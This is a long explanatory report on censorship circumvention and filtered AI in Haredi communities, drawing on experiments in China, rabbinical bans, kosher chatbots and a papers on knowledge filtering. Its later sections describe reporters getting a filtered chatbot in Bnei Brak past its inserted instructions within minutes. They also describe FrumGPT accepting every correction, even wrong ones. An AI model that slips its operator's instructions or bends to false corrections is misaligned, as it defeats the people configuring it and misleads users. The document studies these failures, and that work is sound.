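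Asking parents about their children adds another source of error. *Israeli teens using AI faster than schools can adapt, survey warns* (JNS) describes an Israel Internet Association survey in which most of the Jewish teenagers said they used AI tools at least occasionally, and parents often underestimated how much. Few of those families had much to hide, whereas a parent in a strict household who knew about a second device would probably have confiscated it.

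Traffic data avoid the problem of false answers because they record what devices do. A phone company could count the kosher lines and ordinary data plans in use in a Haredi neighbourhood and compare the counts with what residents tell pollsters. The gap would give some idea of the under-reporting, though the data couldn't distinguish a hidden phone from a visitor's, or a daughter's from her father's. They would also miss almost all use of local models, which work offline.

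Indirect questioning lets people admit something without exposing themselves. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first version in 1965. In a simple later form, each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or the result of the coin toss. If 60% of the sample say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%.

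The coin adds noise, so at a true rate of 20%, the method needs about six times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With the 795 people in the Israel Internet Association's telephone survey, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so an estimate that 5% have a hidden phone would be hard to distinguish from zero. Respondents also have to believe that the coin protects them, and someone who has lied to a school for years may say "no" whatever the coin shows.

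## What happens when people are given unfiltered access: experiments

Even a survey that got honest answers would count only the people who had already found a way around a filter, and couldn't show what everyone else would do if given one. The best evidence on that comes from Beijing, where two economists gave university students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months.

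Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that hardly any students given only unfiltered access read the political news their government blocks. Students who were also encouraged to read it for a few months kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and their opinions changed. A longer draft, Chen and Yang (2018), gives the design and numbers in detail.

### Who received what

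China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites. At the time of the experiment, these included Google, YouTube, Facebook and nine of the world's twenty most visited news sites. Students could have bought a VPN to get past the block for $25 a month or less, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated using one when the study began. Even so, only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly paid for such a tool.

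In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited undergraduates at two Beijing universities, one of them among the most selective in the country. They didn't mention censorship when recruiting. They set aside students who already had a tool for getting around it and randomly divided the rest into four groups.

| Group | Students at the start | Students who finished |
|---|---|---|
| No access, no encouragement | 185 | 137 |
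| Encouragement only | 328 | 259 |
| Access only | 313 | 244 |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | 490 |
| Already had a tool, so not randomised | 331 | 242 |
| Total | 1,807 | 1,372 |

The table shows why accounts of the study give different sample sizes. The paper's introduction gives 1,800, the number of students recruited. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives 1,400, which is probably the number who finished. The study randomised 1,476 students.

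Students given access received a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market, which took less than a minute to set up and then ran by default. Encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters describing blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese outlets. For the next two, they could take four short quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers that were easy to find only on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. The group that received encouragement without access served to check whether the newsletters themselves changed people's opinions. On almost every measure, those students ended up no different from students who received nothing.

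The study also avoids much of the trouble with surveys, because the tool's server recorded which foreign sites the students visited. Chen and Yang still had to ask about opinions, and they tested for concealment with a method related to the coin toss. Half the students saw four harmless statements plus "I completely trust the central government of China", and reported only how many of the five they agreed with. The other half counted their agreement with the four harmless statements and answered the sensitive one directly. The difference between the two average counts shows how many people in the first half agreed with the sensitive statement, without revealing which ones. By this method 69.7% did not completely trust the government, close to the 68.9% who said so when asked directly, so these students were not hiding much.

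### One hundred students, from offer to reading

If 100 students received only the free account, about 55 would activate it and about 40 would become active users, at the rates Chen and Yang report. Active users are those who used the account on more than 40 days after the encouragement period ended. Fewer than 5% of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week, so at most two of the 100 students would become regular readers.

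Chen and Yang gave 100 randomly chosen students a subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time and through the same channels as the offer of unfiltered access. Within a week, 86% of them had activated it, so the students who didn't take up unfiltered access hadn't simply overlooked the offer.

Of every 100 students given the same account plus the newsletters and quizzes, about 68 activated it and 46 became active users, only six more than with access alone. After the encouragement ended, active users in this group spent an average of about eight minutes a week on the Times, compared with little more than one minute for active users given access alone. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged about 13 minutes. When the free subscription ran out, 23 in every 100 students in the encouraged group paid to renew it, and 52 either renewed or meant to buy some other tool.

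About 21% of the students given access alone also intended to keep paying for it, though almost none of them read foreign news, so they valued the uncensored internet for other things. Active users in this group spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, including 23 on entertainment, 17 on Google's services and 6 on pornography.

The claim that access changes little therefore holds for political news, but not for blocked material in general. Of the participants who used the tool, roughly three quarters of the men and three fifths of the women visited a pornographic site at least once, even though they knew the server logged their browsing under an anonymous number. For a filter like Radiant Mobile's, which exists mainly to block pornography, this would be a leak that many people used without any encouragement.

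### Why a free tool was not enough

Chen and Yang consider several reasons why so few students looked for the news. Fewer than 1% were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it wasn't the reason. The newsletters told students where to look but barely changed how much they read. Reading rose when the quizzes began. Chen and Yang had deliberately kept the quiz prizes too small to outweigh a serious fear of the authorities, so they infer that fear wasn't the main obstacle either.

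Chen and Yang's preferred explanation is that the students underrated what they were missing. They model the choice as a gambler's problem. Someone who believes that a slot machine pays badly won't play it, and so never discovers that it pays well. Similarly, a student who thinks foreign news adds little to what Chinese papers have told him has no reason to read it, and so never tests that belief. The quizzes in effect paid students to read foreign news. Afterwards, the students rated foreign outlets as more valuable and more trustworthy, and domestic ones as more heavily censored.

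The experiment can't rule out other explanations. Students may have formed a habit, or the first visit may have been mentally harder than later ones. Whichever explanation is right, anyone running a filter will find it easier to keep a person away from a forbidden source if that person has never used it. Yang drew a lesson for opponents of censorship, telling the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." But his own newsletters did that and failed, so people probably also need a reason to look more than once.

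### What the reading changed

Students who had both access and encouragement learned more about censored events and became more critical of their government. On a scale from 0 to 10, their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than that of unexposed students, or about a fifth lower. They also rated its economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower. Students with access alone showed much smaller changes, most of which could have been due to chance.

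The overall shift across all outcomes was moderate. Chen and Yang ranked all participants by how closely they resembled someone with uncensored views, and the median student in the encouraged group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The changes were larger among students who had known less at the start and among those who had thought better of the government. The latter result weakens the idea that people behind filters are already too committed to change their views.

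Uncensored reading didn't make the students right about everything. Asked to predict where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017, with a bonus for accuracy, the encouraged group guessed about 3,046, well below the actual close of 3,307. By the paper's figures, the unexposed students guessed some 317 points higher than the encouraged group, overestimating the close by only about 60 points. The encouraged students also became too optimistic about American economic growth.

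Encouraged access appears to have made students more likely to consider leaving. Among students without it, 21.1% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad. The share was 13.5 percentage points higher in the encouraged group, or about 35%, which is the 64% increase that SCCEI reports. The encouraged students were no more likely to have joined protests or voted in local elections. Their plans to go abroad were only stated intentions, and the study ended before anyone could count how many left.

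### How far the news travelled

One person who reads uncensored news can inform many who never look for it, if she talks about it. Chinese students live four to a room, so Chen and Yang could compare students whose roommates had access with students whose roommates did not. When one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. The effect was larger for a sensational story, the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore wealth. Among untreated students, 56% knew about the foreign leaders named in the leak, compared with 78% of those who had one treated roommate.

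Chen and Yang suggest three reasons why most news travelled poorly. People who haven't heard of an event can't ask about it, so informed students have to raise it, which they may think unwise. Informed students also tend to assume that everyone already knows. And three quarters of the students who had tools before the study had a roommate who also used one.

Chen and Yang used these rates to simulate the whole student body. They estimated that free access for everyone would raise the share who could answer the Panama Papers question by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement for everyone would raise it by another 30 points, to 98%. The simulation assumes that the government would not react, which they acknowledge is unlikely. Still, it shows how a leaky filter can keep working while few people want what it blocks, but stop working once many people do.

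### When a block is sudden

If a filter works because few people want to get around it, events that increase that demand should weaken it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied such an event in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), which Chen and Yang cite as the closest work to their own. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram without warning. Millions of people in mainland China used the site, most of them for photographs and celebrities.

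Hobbs and Roberts collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. When China blocked Instagram, the number of people in their sample posting each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, so the block stopped nearly half. The rest could only have posted by evading the firewall. Many had evidently just learned how, because one VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th place among iPhone downloads in China to sixth. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes a forum where users were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. The Open Technology Fund, which finances anti-censorship tools, points out that these people could have used a VPN all along but got one only when Instagram disappeared.

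People who buy a VPN to get back to one blocked site can also use it to reach the others. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose to about six times the usual number, and the new users mostly followed entertainers. But views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose, including pages about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from defiance, because it can happen to people who don't resent the censorship or care about politics and only want to keep up an old habit.

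The gateway effect seems to conflict with the Beijing experiment, where students given a VPN watched videos for a year and a half without turning to the news. Most of the difference comes from the number of people involved. Three years after the block, Hobbs and Roberts looked at which Twitter users discussed the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo. About three times as many of them as expected had joined in the week of the block. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was only about half as likely as an ordinary new user to discuss his death. A low rate among millions of people still produces a visible political audience, but it would be hard to detect among 313 students. Chen and Yang also couldn't tell what their students read on Facebook or Twitter, because the connections were encrypted.

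### When a crisis makes people look

Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, examined a case in which the government had blocked nothing new. After Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, the number of people in China posting to Twitter in Chinese each day rose by up to 40%, then settled about 10% above its old level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, activity doubled and was still double a month later. Chang and colleagues estimated that there were about 320,000 new users, scaling up from the small minority whose posts show a location.

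To test whether the newcomers only wanted news of the virus or relief from boredom, Chang and colleagues compared new followers from the mainland with new followers from Hong Kong, which has no firewall. The mainland surge was disproportionately large for foreign news agencies, independent journalists and activists. It was small for Chinese state media, and entertainers saw a slight relative decline. A year later, almost nine in ten of those who had followed the sensitive accounts still did.

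On Chinese-language Wikipedia, views of past leaders such as Mao Zedong rose 42% more than views of the encyclopaedia as a whole, though the epidemic gave readers no obvious reason to look them up. Chang and colleagues argue that this spillover is peculiar to censored countries, and they compare it with Wikipedia in languages whose main countries had early outbreaks but did not block the site. Relative to other pages, interest in past leaders fell in Persian and Russian but rose by 21% in German and 17% in Italian, so the increase was larger in Chinese but not unique to it. Page views are also counted by language, so they don't show which country readers were in.

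Both episodes fit the gambler's problem. A settled filter works on people who have never valued what it hides and who have found substitutes, such as the Chinese social networks that grew up in place of the foreign ones. A sudden block takes away something its users already value, and a crisis creates an urgent question that the approved sources are slow to answer. Either one gives people a reason to learn how to evade the filter, and once they have learned, they can reach the whole uncensored internet with almost no further effort. Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect to be strongest where the block is abrupt, nothing can replace the lost service, and evasion carries little risk of punishment. A censor who understands this will move slowly, as China did when it slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely.

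### What carries over to a religious community

A child who grows up with only a kosher phone is as used to filtering as anyone can be. She has never had Instagram, so she doesn't miss it. If she has learned, as Malki had, that everything outside is monstrous, she probably undervalues it far more than the Beijing students undervalued the Times. The finding that access alone doesn't lead people to seek out blocked material seems likely to hold for her, at least for arguments about religion or history. It is less likely to hold for films, music and sex, which the students sought out unprompted and which religious filters also forbid.

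Sudden bans are probably riskier for a community than old ones. The Haredi men who dropped their stricter filters to keep using AI at work behaved much like the Instagram users. Banning chatbots now that people rely on them may lead to more evasion than banning them before anyone had tried one. Private crises, such as the hurried match Malki faced, may matter as much as public ones.

The comparison is weakest on punishment. The students were adults living away from their parents, and the state rarely troubled individuals for using a VPN. A $2.50 prize was enough to get them reading, but it would not tempt a Haredi seventeen-year-old whose school place was at risk. Hobbs and Roberts expect fear of punishment to weaken the gateway effect. Fear should also slow the spread of information between members, since telling a sister about biblical criticism is riskier than telling a roommate about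 the Panama Papers.

The random assignment also excluded anyone who had already bought a tool, 22% of the participants at the more selective university. These are the people who matter most to an argument about exit. Chen and Yang therefore measured what access does for people who had not sought it out. Yisroel, with his years of secret reading, would have been in the excluded group. Someone like him already wants access, so a new route past the filter could matter a great deal to him even if it has no effect on his neighbours.

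Those neighbours would need what the quizzes gave the students, a reason to keep returning to the forbidden source until they could judge it for themselves. A friend on a forum might provide one, and perhaps so might a chatbot that answers whatever questions they already have. It would be harder for them to act on what they learned as the students did, by applying to foreign universities. That is a respectable way to leave, and the students' families may well have been proud of them, but a young Hasidic woman who reaches the same point has no equivalent way out.

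## How filtered AI assistants perform when tested

A chatbot may give a young woman in that position her first chance to question an outside source in private. Rabbis have tried to keep chatbots away from their followers, and a few entrepreneurs have offered filtered versions. When journalists asked these filtered chatbots ordinary questions, the answers mostly followed the community's accepted views. Reporters who pushed harder, on a strictly filtered computer in Bnei Brak, got past the rules within minutes. Laboratory work suggests that a model that never learned the forbidden material would be much harder to get around, though it would also be much less useful.

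### The bans of 2023 and the first kosher chatbots

Cooper (2025), in *Hasidic approaches to AI*, counts Skver, a Hasidic group in New Square, New York, among the first to respond to the new chatbots. On 27 April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, the sixteen members of Skver's rabbinical court forbade their followers to use AI in "every way and form, even via phone", as translated in Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023). The rabbis objected that a chatbot amounted to unfiltered internet access. According to VINnews, they also warned that people could reach one by text message or from a simple phone.

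In June 2023, 25 prominent Haredi rabbis signed a broader proclamation against chatbots. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI* (2023) quotes their complaint that AI can bring in all the abominable views of the world. An essay in Sapir compares the proclamation with a ban from January 2000, in which 29 Haredi rabbis declared the internet the greatest menace Jewish culture had ever faced. That ban didn't hold. Fader, quoted in Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, said that the rabbis behind the 2012 stadium rally had also wanted a total ban at first, but soon saw that it was impossible and settled for filters.

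Within days, a friend sent the Skver letter to Moishy Goldstein, a Hasidic music producer and teacher in Brooklyn, and suggested a compromise in which he would build a version of AI that met the rabbis' concerns. Goldstein made Kosher.Chat, which he meant for everyday questions and not for rulings on Jewish law. Taken literally, the Skver letter forbade Kosher.Chat too.

The Jerusalem Post put the same questions to Kosher.Chat and to OpenAI's own chatbot. When asked for heroes, OpenAI's chatbot included Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela in a list of twenty, while Kosher.Chat named Abraham, Moses, King David and Esther. Kosher.Chat declined to rank living rabbis by influence. When asked what "queer" means, it gave a short, correct definition and added that Judaism does not condone same-sex relationships. That answer would give a child who had never met the word information that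 the filter is meant to keep out.

The Post reported no attempt to get Kosher.Chat to break its rules. But Goldstein told the newspaper that Kosher.Chat's knowledge included whatever the underlying OpenAI model had learned in training, plus what he added in response to users' feedback. He had changed how the model answered without removing the material the rabbis feared.

Another early product, FrumGPT, worked by text message and was aimed partly at people who have no internet for religious reasons. Its developer added rabbinic texts to ChatGPT. The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* recounts several days of questioning, in which the bot consistently gave traditional positions on women, homosexuality and other branches of Judaism. It was less reliable on facts, giving the wrong minimum portion of matzo for Passover and naming three rabbis as sceptical of Covid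 vaccines, although one had encouraged vaccination and another had died in 1995.

For a community, these mistakes may matter as much as leaks, because a user could take a made-up ruling for a real one. FrumGPT also accepted every correction the reporter gave it, even when the correction was wrong. A chatbot that changes its answers about matzo so easily may do the same on forbidden subjects. FrumGPT ran on a version of ChatGPT with no information after 2021, so a newer model would probably make fewer factual errors.

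### AI on phones without internet

A chatbot that works by text message or voice call needs no browser on the user's phone. The user texts or calls an ordinary phone number, a computer passes the question to an AI model, and the answer comes back by text or in a synthetic voice. People can therefore reach an AI from a kosher phone that allows calls or texts, and with texts they can do it silently.

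Unfiltered services of this kind prompted the American rabbis' emergency meeting on 4 January 2026 in Lakewood, New Jersey, a large Haredi centre. The heads of more than a dozen yeshivas and the leaders of several Hasidic dynasties attended. According to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*, they resolved to fast, to have schools speak against "open AI", and to promote phones and phone lines that block it. They met again that Thursday, but The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* reported that the rabbis had still set no date for the fast.

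They were worried about more than heresy, and even a perfectly filtered chatbot would not address two of their objections. One rabbi who attended told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear won't be able to cope with friction in real life. Others objected that studying Torah is holy because it takes effort, and that a machine removes the effort.

In Israel, a rabbinical committee blocks telephone numbers on kosher lines. The United States has no equivalent, as Israel National News points out, so American communities turned to blocks on the phones themselves. On 7 January, Let's Talk Tech (2026), a bulletin for Haredi educators, recommended one phone with an AI block and warned that another approved model still allowed AI calls. It also reported that some yeshiva students were delaying a software update on a third model to keep a loophole open.

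Six weeks later, the list of blocked phones had grown to several makes, according to Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026). The blocks required a fully updated phone, and on one model they did not yet work properly. The bulletin advised yeshivas to block the best-known AI phone numbers on their own lines. It predicted that this would solve most of the problem, but acknowledged that anyone can create a new number that forwards calls to such a service and that nobody can keep track of them all. A phone seller sponsors the bulletin, so it has a financial interest in expressing confidence in blocked phones.

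The same bulletin points out that a chatbot has more influence on kosher phone users because the filter removes their other sources. An office worker with internet access checks the weather on one site and the news on another, and uses AI for particular tasks. Someone whose only outside source is a chatbot on a simple phone asks it about everything.

The blocks didn't reassure everyone. In May 2026, the Satmar Rebbe, who leads one of the largest Hasidic groups, told his followers in an emergency broadcast that any phone in the home, even a kosher one, could connect to AI in a moment. According to Israel National News, he said families had been able to keep computers and smartphones out of the house but had no such solution for AI. He ordered anyone who knew of an AI user to inform the user's school or other institution. He had strong reasons to make the danger sound urgent, so his speech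 is weak evidence that the new phones were failing, but he was clearly unwilling to rely on them.

### Rules against conversation

The Ger (also spelled Gur) movement banned conversing with AI in February 2026. According to Israel National News, the ban covers phones, computers and automated customer service. It permits output-only tools, such as image generators, but only with approval from the movement's supervisory centre.

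The rabbis explained the ban by saying that many people had found a "new, available and convenient friend" in AI. The distinction between conversational AI and fixed tools also makes technical sense, because a user who can reply can rephrase a refused question, ask for more detail or steer the discussion elsewhere. A fixed tool offers far fewer such opportunities. The exception for fixed tools still leaves a gap, since an image generator can draw things the rabbis would not want anyone to see.

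Karlin-Stolin, another Hasidic group, lets teenagers get answers from AI only through their parents. Under guidelines described by Israel National News, teenagers may not use AI themselves, by text or by voice, even with their parents in the room. Instead, a parent asks the question and passes on whatever is suitable. Teenagers can't get around this with clever wording, because a parent reads every answer first. The rule also stops them from asking anything they wouldn't ask their parents, which includes most of what Malki wanted to know.

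### The test in Bnei Brak

The best evidence on a filtered chatbot in actual use comes from a test that Shomrim published on 30 April 2026. Its reporters went to a computer centre in Bnei Brak for Haredi residents who have no computer at home. The filter there had once allowed only e-mail and government websites, but it now also allowed ChatGPT. The filtering company said on its website that it controlled such conversations by inserting instructions into the AI itself.

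The chatbot did not discuss forbidden subjects at first, but Spiriton reports that the instructions stopped working within a few minutes. In a conversation about sexual orientation, the chatbot warned of the harm that conversion therapy can do, explained how to contact support groups, and encouraged the supposed student to think more independently of his community. A discussion of God moved on to several kinds of theology, including some that deny a supreme being. The chatbot also urged him to enlist for military service, from which most yeshiva students had long been exempt, and gave him contact details.

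In the last of these answers, the chatbot claimed that Jewish law clearly obliges everyone to fight when the nation is in danger. Haredi rabbis reject that conclusion, and a student who had asked one of them would have heard a learned case against it. The filter let through a confident opinion on a disputed question, expressed in terms the student had been brought up to respect.

The news outlet Shomrim ran this test once, on one computer with one company's filter. It did not publish a count of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown, and the company may have tightened its instructions since. The reporters knew what they were looking for and risked nothing by trying, whereas a student would have been typing in a small, crowded room where a neighbour could read the screen. The test shows that a leak was possible under strict filtering, but not that any resident had used it.

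The result is still plausible because it fits what users say. David, the 32-year-old whose friends dropped their filters, told Spiriton that his own filter tried to stop him asking about Jewish law, but that there was always a way round it. He said that steering the AI with added instructions worked only some of the time. This is one man's account of a few people he knows, but if his friends are typical, the strictest instructions could cause more leaks than looser ones, since a person who removes the filter gets the whole internet.

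Allowing a chatbot also undid much of the old filter's design. The computer centre had used an allow list, which relies on checking each site before approving it. Nobody can check in advance what a chatbot will write, so once it was on the list, the centre depended on instructions that worked like a block list.

### Why instructions leave the knowledge within reach

An inserted instruction is text the model processes alongside the user's messages. It makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, which hold everything the model learned in training. The filter therefore has to block the material again at every turn of the conversation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites extensive earlier research showing that users can reliably get forbidden material out of models through wording alone, even when developers have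 trained the models to refuse.

Historians and psychologists meet the same difficulty when they want a model that knows only what people knew in, say, 1930. The easy method is to tell a modern model to answer as if it had been trained then, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a question is connected to later events only through cause and effect. A modern model asked to judge a 1928 policy may be influenced by the Depression without mentioning it. Similarly, a chatbot told never to mention evolution may still explain antibiotic resistance in terms that depend on it.

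A community can add a second program that reads each question and answer and blocks the bad ones. O'Brien and colleagues expect such checks to stop many attempts but not all. A knowledge filter is more thorough if the model can't work out the missing facts from what it learned.

### *Deep Ignorance* and the knowledge filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested this remedy on a subject far from religion. They wanted to know whether a developer could publish a model's weights without giving away knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used a published set of questions on related but harmless biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design but differed in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

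The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and approved any with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training text. A small AI classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then check which of the remaining documents really dealt with the unwanted topics.

The researchers also tried the cruder method of discarding every document the word list flagged. In the last phase of training, which uses higher-quality text, this removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced that to 5%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as acceptable.

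The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two biology tests, in which they could not compare the possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning did not decline overall. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

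The filter did not work against material supplied in the conversation. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. A filtered model answered them well when given the relevant summary, even though it had never learned the facts. A pupil with a knowledge-filtered tutor could likewise paste in a page of biblical criticism and ask for an explanation. As O'Brien and colleagues remark about search tools, someone who can find the page could also read it unaided, so the model adds only a little. Letting the model search the web would weaken the filter more, because the model would then find the pages itself.

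### How far the result carries over to religion

The biology in the experiment is specialised, and most of it appears in a small share of documents. Many things that religious communities want to hide appear much more widely. Romantic love is in most novels, and the age of the Earth comes up in writing about oil, fossils and stars. Removing every trace of such topics would also remove a great deal of ordinary knowledge, but if a filter removed only the obvious documents, the model could piece together the rest from what remained.

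O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but fails for attitudes. They point to two other teams that removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. If this is right, a community could filter the evidence for evolution out of a model more easily than it could filter out tolerance. The chatbot's advice in Bnei Brak to think for oneself reflects an attitude found all over modern writing, so deleting books on a list of subjects could not remove it.

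A community might also want to teach the model different claims, for instance that the world is less than six thousand years old. O'Brien and colleagues tried a version of this by adding false documents about the forbidden biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and in some cases the models did better on the forbidden questions afterwards. The researchers suspect their documents were too disconnected to form a coherent picture. A religious tradition has a far more coherent literature, so the method might work there, but nobody appears to have tried it.

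Putting forbidden knowledge back into a model would also be cheaper if the filtering were religious. O'Brien and colleagues are confident partly because good text about dangerous biology is hard to obtain. Creating the question set and its accompanying documents had cost more than $200,000. Text about evolution is free in any public library. But the person adding it would still need the model's files and considerable computing power, which a teenager at a public terminal does not have.

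### Models that stop at 1913

A second demonstration comes from models trained only on text published before a chosen year. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. They report reasonable performance on tests of language understanding. Talkie, described in *Time Machine Experiments*, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff years from 1913 to 1946.

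These projects come closer than O'Brien and colleagues' to what a strict community would want, because they work like an allow list. But outside knowledge still gets back in easily. Talkie's builders avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because such tools can insert present-day facts into old text. Luo and colleagues needed examples to teach their model to answer questions, but examples written today carry today's ideas, so they restricted the answers to vocabulary from the historical documents. They also wrote a test based on 2,344 events to check what the model knew and whether it kept to its cutoff.

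A cutoff date is a much simpler rule than a religious standard, because anyone can check whether a book appeared before 1913, while two rabbis may disagree about whether it is fit to read. But limiting a model to old books doesn't make it any safer for faith. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and German scholars were arguing long before the First World War that the Torah had several authors. A model trained only on text from before 1913 could discuss both at length, even though its training text would contain nothing about smartphones.

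### What a community would pay

Computing power would be the smallest obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, that is about 16,000 hours on a single high-end H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, training would cost about $50,000. The filtering run, which used 80 of these chips for a day and a half, would add about $9,000. A community that can fill a baseball stadium could raise that much, though these sums leave out salaries and failed attempts.

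Skilled people would be harder to find. The community would need engineers who can train a model and reviewers who can recognise heresy even in a chemistry textbook. The reviewers would have to read much of what the filter is meant to hide. O'Brien and colleagues left out the further training that turns a model into a fluent chatbot, and the community would have to do that training without bringing back what it had removed.

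The difficulty is greater in languages with less text. The Polish project gathered 3.1 billion words, a small fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used for English. The approved literature in Yiddish is presumably smaller still. A model trained only on that literature might write pious prose but would be little help with an invoice or a maths problem.

The largest drawback would be reduced usefulness. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot compete with other open models of the same size, let alone with the systems Haredi designers and accountants use at work. Part of the gap comes from their limited budget rather than the filter, so a richer sponsor could narrow it. But David's friends gave up their filters over a smaller loss of quality, so they would probably not accept a model this weak.

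O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a cheaper method that uses extra training to scramble a finished model's processing of chosen topics. Circuit breaking worked about as well as the filter against ordinary questions, and it also made it harder for the model to use forbidden material supplied in the conversation. It failed quickly once anyone trained the model further, even on harmless text, but this matters little on a public terminal, where users can't alter the model. A community could take a capable open-weight model, train it on approved texts, and apply circuit breaking last. No one seems to have tested this on religious subjects, which are much broader than the biology in the experiment.

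A small knowledge-filtered model makes more sense for children, who need help with arithmetic and spelling rather than paid work. Parents could keep a stronger model for their jobs, restricted only by instructions, but children living in the same flat might then be able to use it.

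## What an open-weight model on a personal device can supply

A teenager could get an unrestricted model without borrowing the one their parents use for work. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4, a family of free open-weight models, the two smallest of which run on a phone. Without an internet connection, a teenager can use them to learn about evolution or talk through a hurried engagement. But the models get many facts wrong, their training data ends in January 2025, and they can't put anyone in touch with another person.

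### One transfer, then nothing to inspect

A local model needs a network only to download the file, and not even then if the file comes on a memory stick. After that the phone does all the calculation itself, so a filter like Radiant Mobile's has no traffic to block or log. A hidden browser, by contrast, sends a new request for each page, and a network filter can refuse the request or record its destination. A local model works as well in a flat in Bnei Brak as on the cruise ships and aeroplanes where Android Authority's *Google Gemma 4 in your pocket* (2026) suggests it would be handy.

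A network filter can stop a model only while it is being downloaded. *Google AI Edge Gallery* (Willison, 2026) lists the smallest model, E2B, as a 2.54 GB download, which is smaller than many films and would take about 17 minutes on a 20-megabit connection. A filter could block the sites that offer the file, but only on the network it controls, so someone could download the model to a phone elsewhere and bring it home.

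Google's own app for these models doesn't save conversations, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. Willison considers this a fault because he would like to keep his chats, but in a household where parents check phones, it removes the most obvious evidence. Some of the app's extras, such as Wikipedia search and maps, need a connection, and using them sends ordinary requests that a filter can see.

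A text-only copy of Wikipedia can be read offline from a large memory stick and is more accurate than any model small enough for a phone, but the reader has to know what to look up. Someone who has never met the phrase "documentary hypothesis", the theory that the Torah combines several earlier sources, can't search for it. But she can ask a model why some stories in Genesis seem to be told twice, and learn the phrase from the reply. She can then tell the model how her teacher explained the repetition and ask what scholars say about that explanation.

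### How much memory a model needs

Whether a device can run a model depends mostly on its working memory, or RAM, because the processor needs quick access to the parameters for every word it produces. The amount is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, plus working space

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per parameter. They can then round the parameters to 8, 4 or even 2 bits, which is called quantisation. This shrinks the model in proportion but loses some quality. Google limits the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so the model learns to compensate for it.

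A desktop model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than any gaming card holds, and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger. For the Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, Google estimates 14.4 GB at 4 bits, while the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by the team that built the models, gives 16.2 GB. The second figure works out to about five bits per parameter. The rounding method also has to store a scaling factor for every block of numbers, and some parts of the model are probably stored at higher precision.

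The working space that holds the conversation so far adds little to the total. For the same model, the report gives a figure of 0.28 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words, though other designs use more. About 17 or 18 GB is therefore a sensible allowance for a 27-billion-parameter model, which fits easily on a top gaming card with 32 GB.

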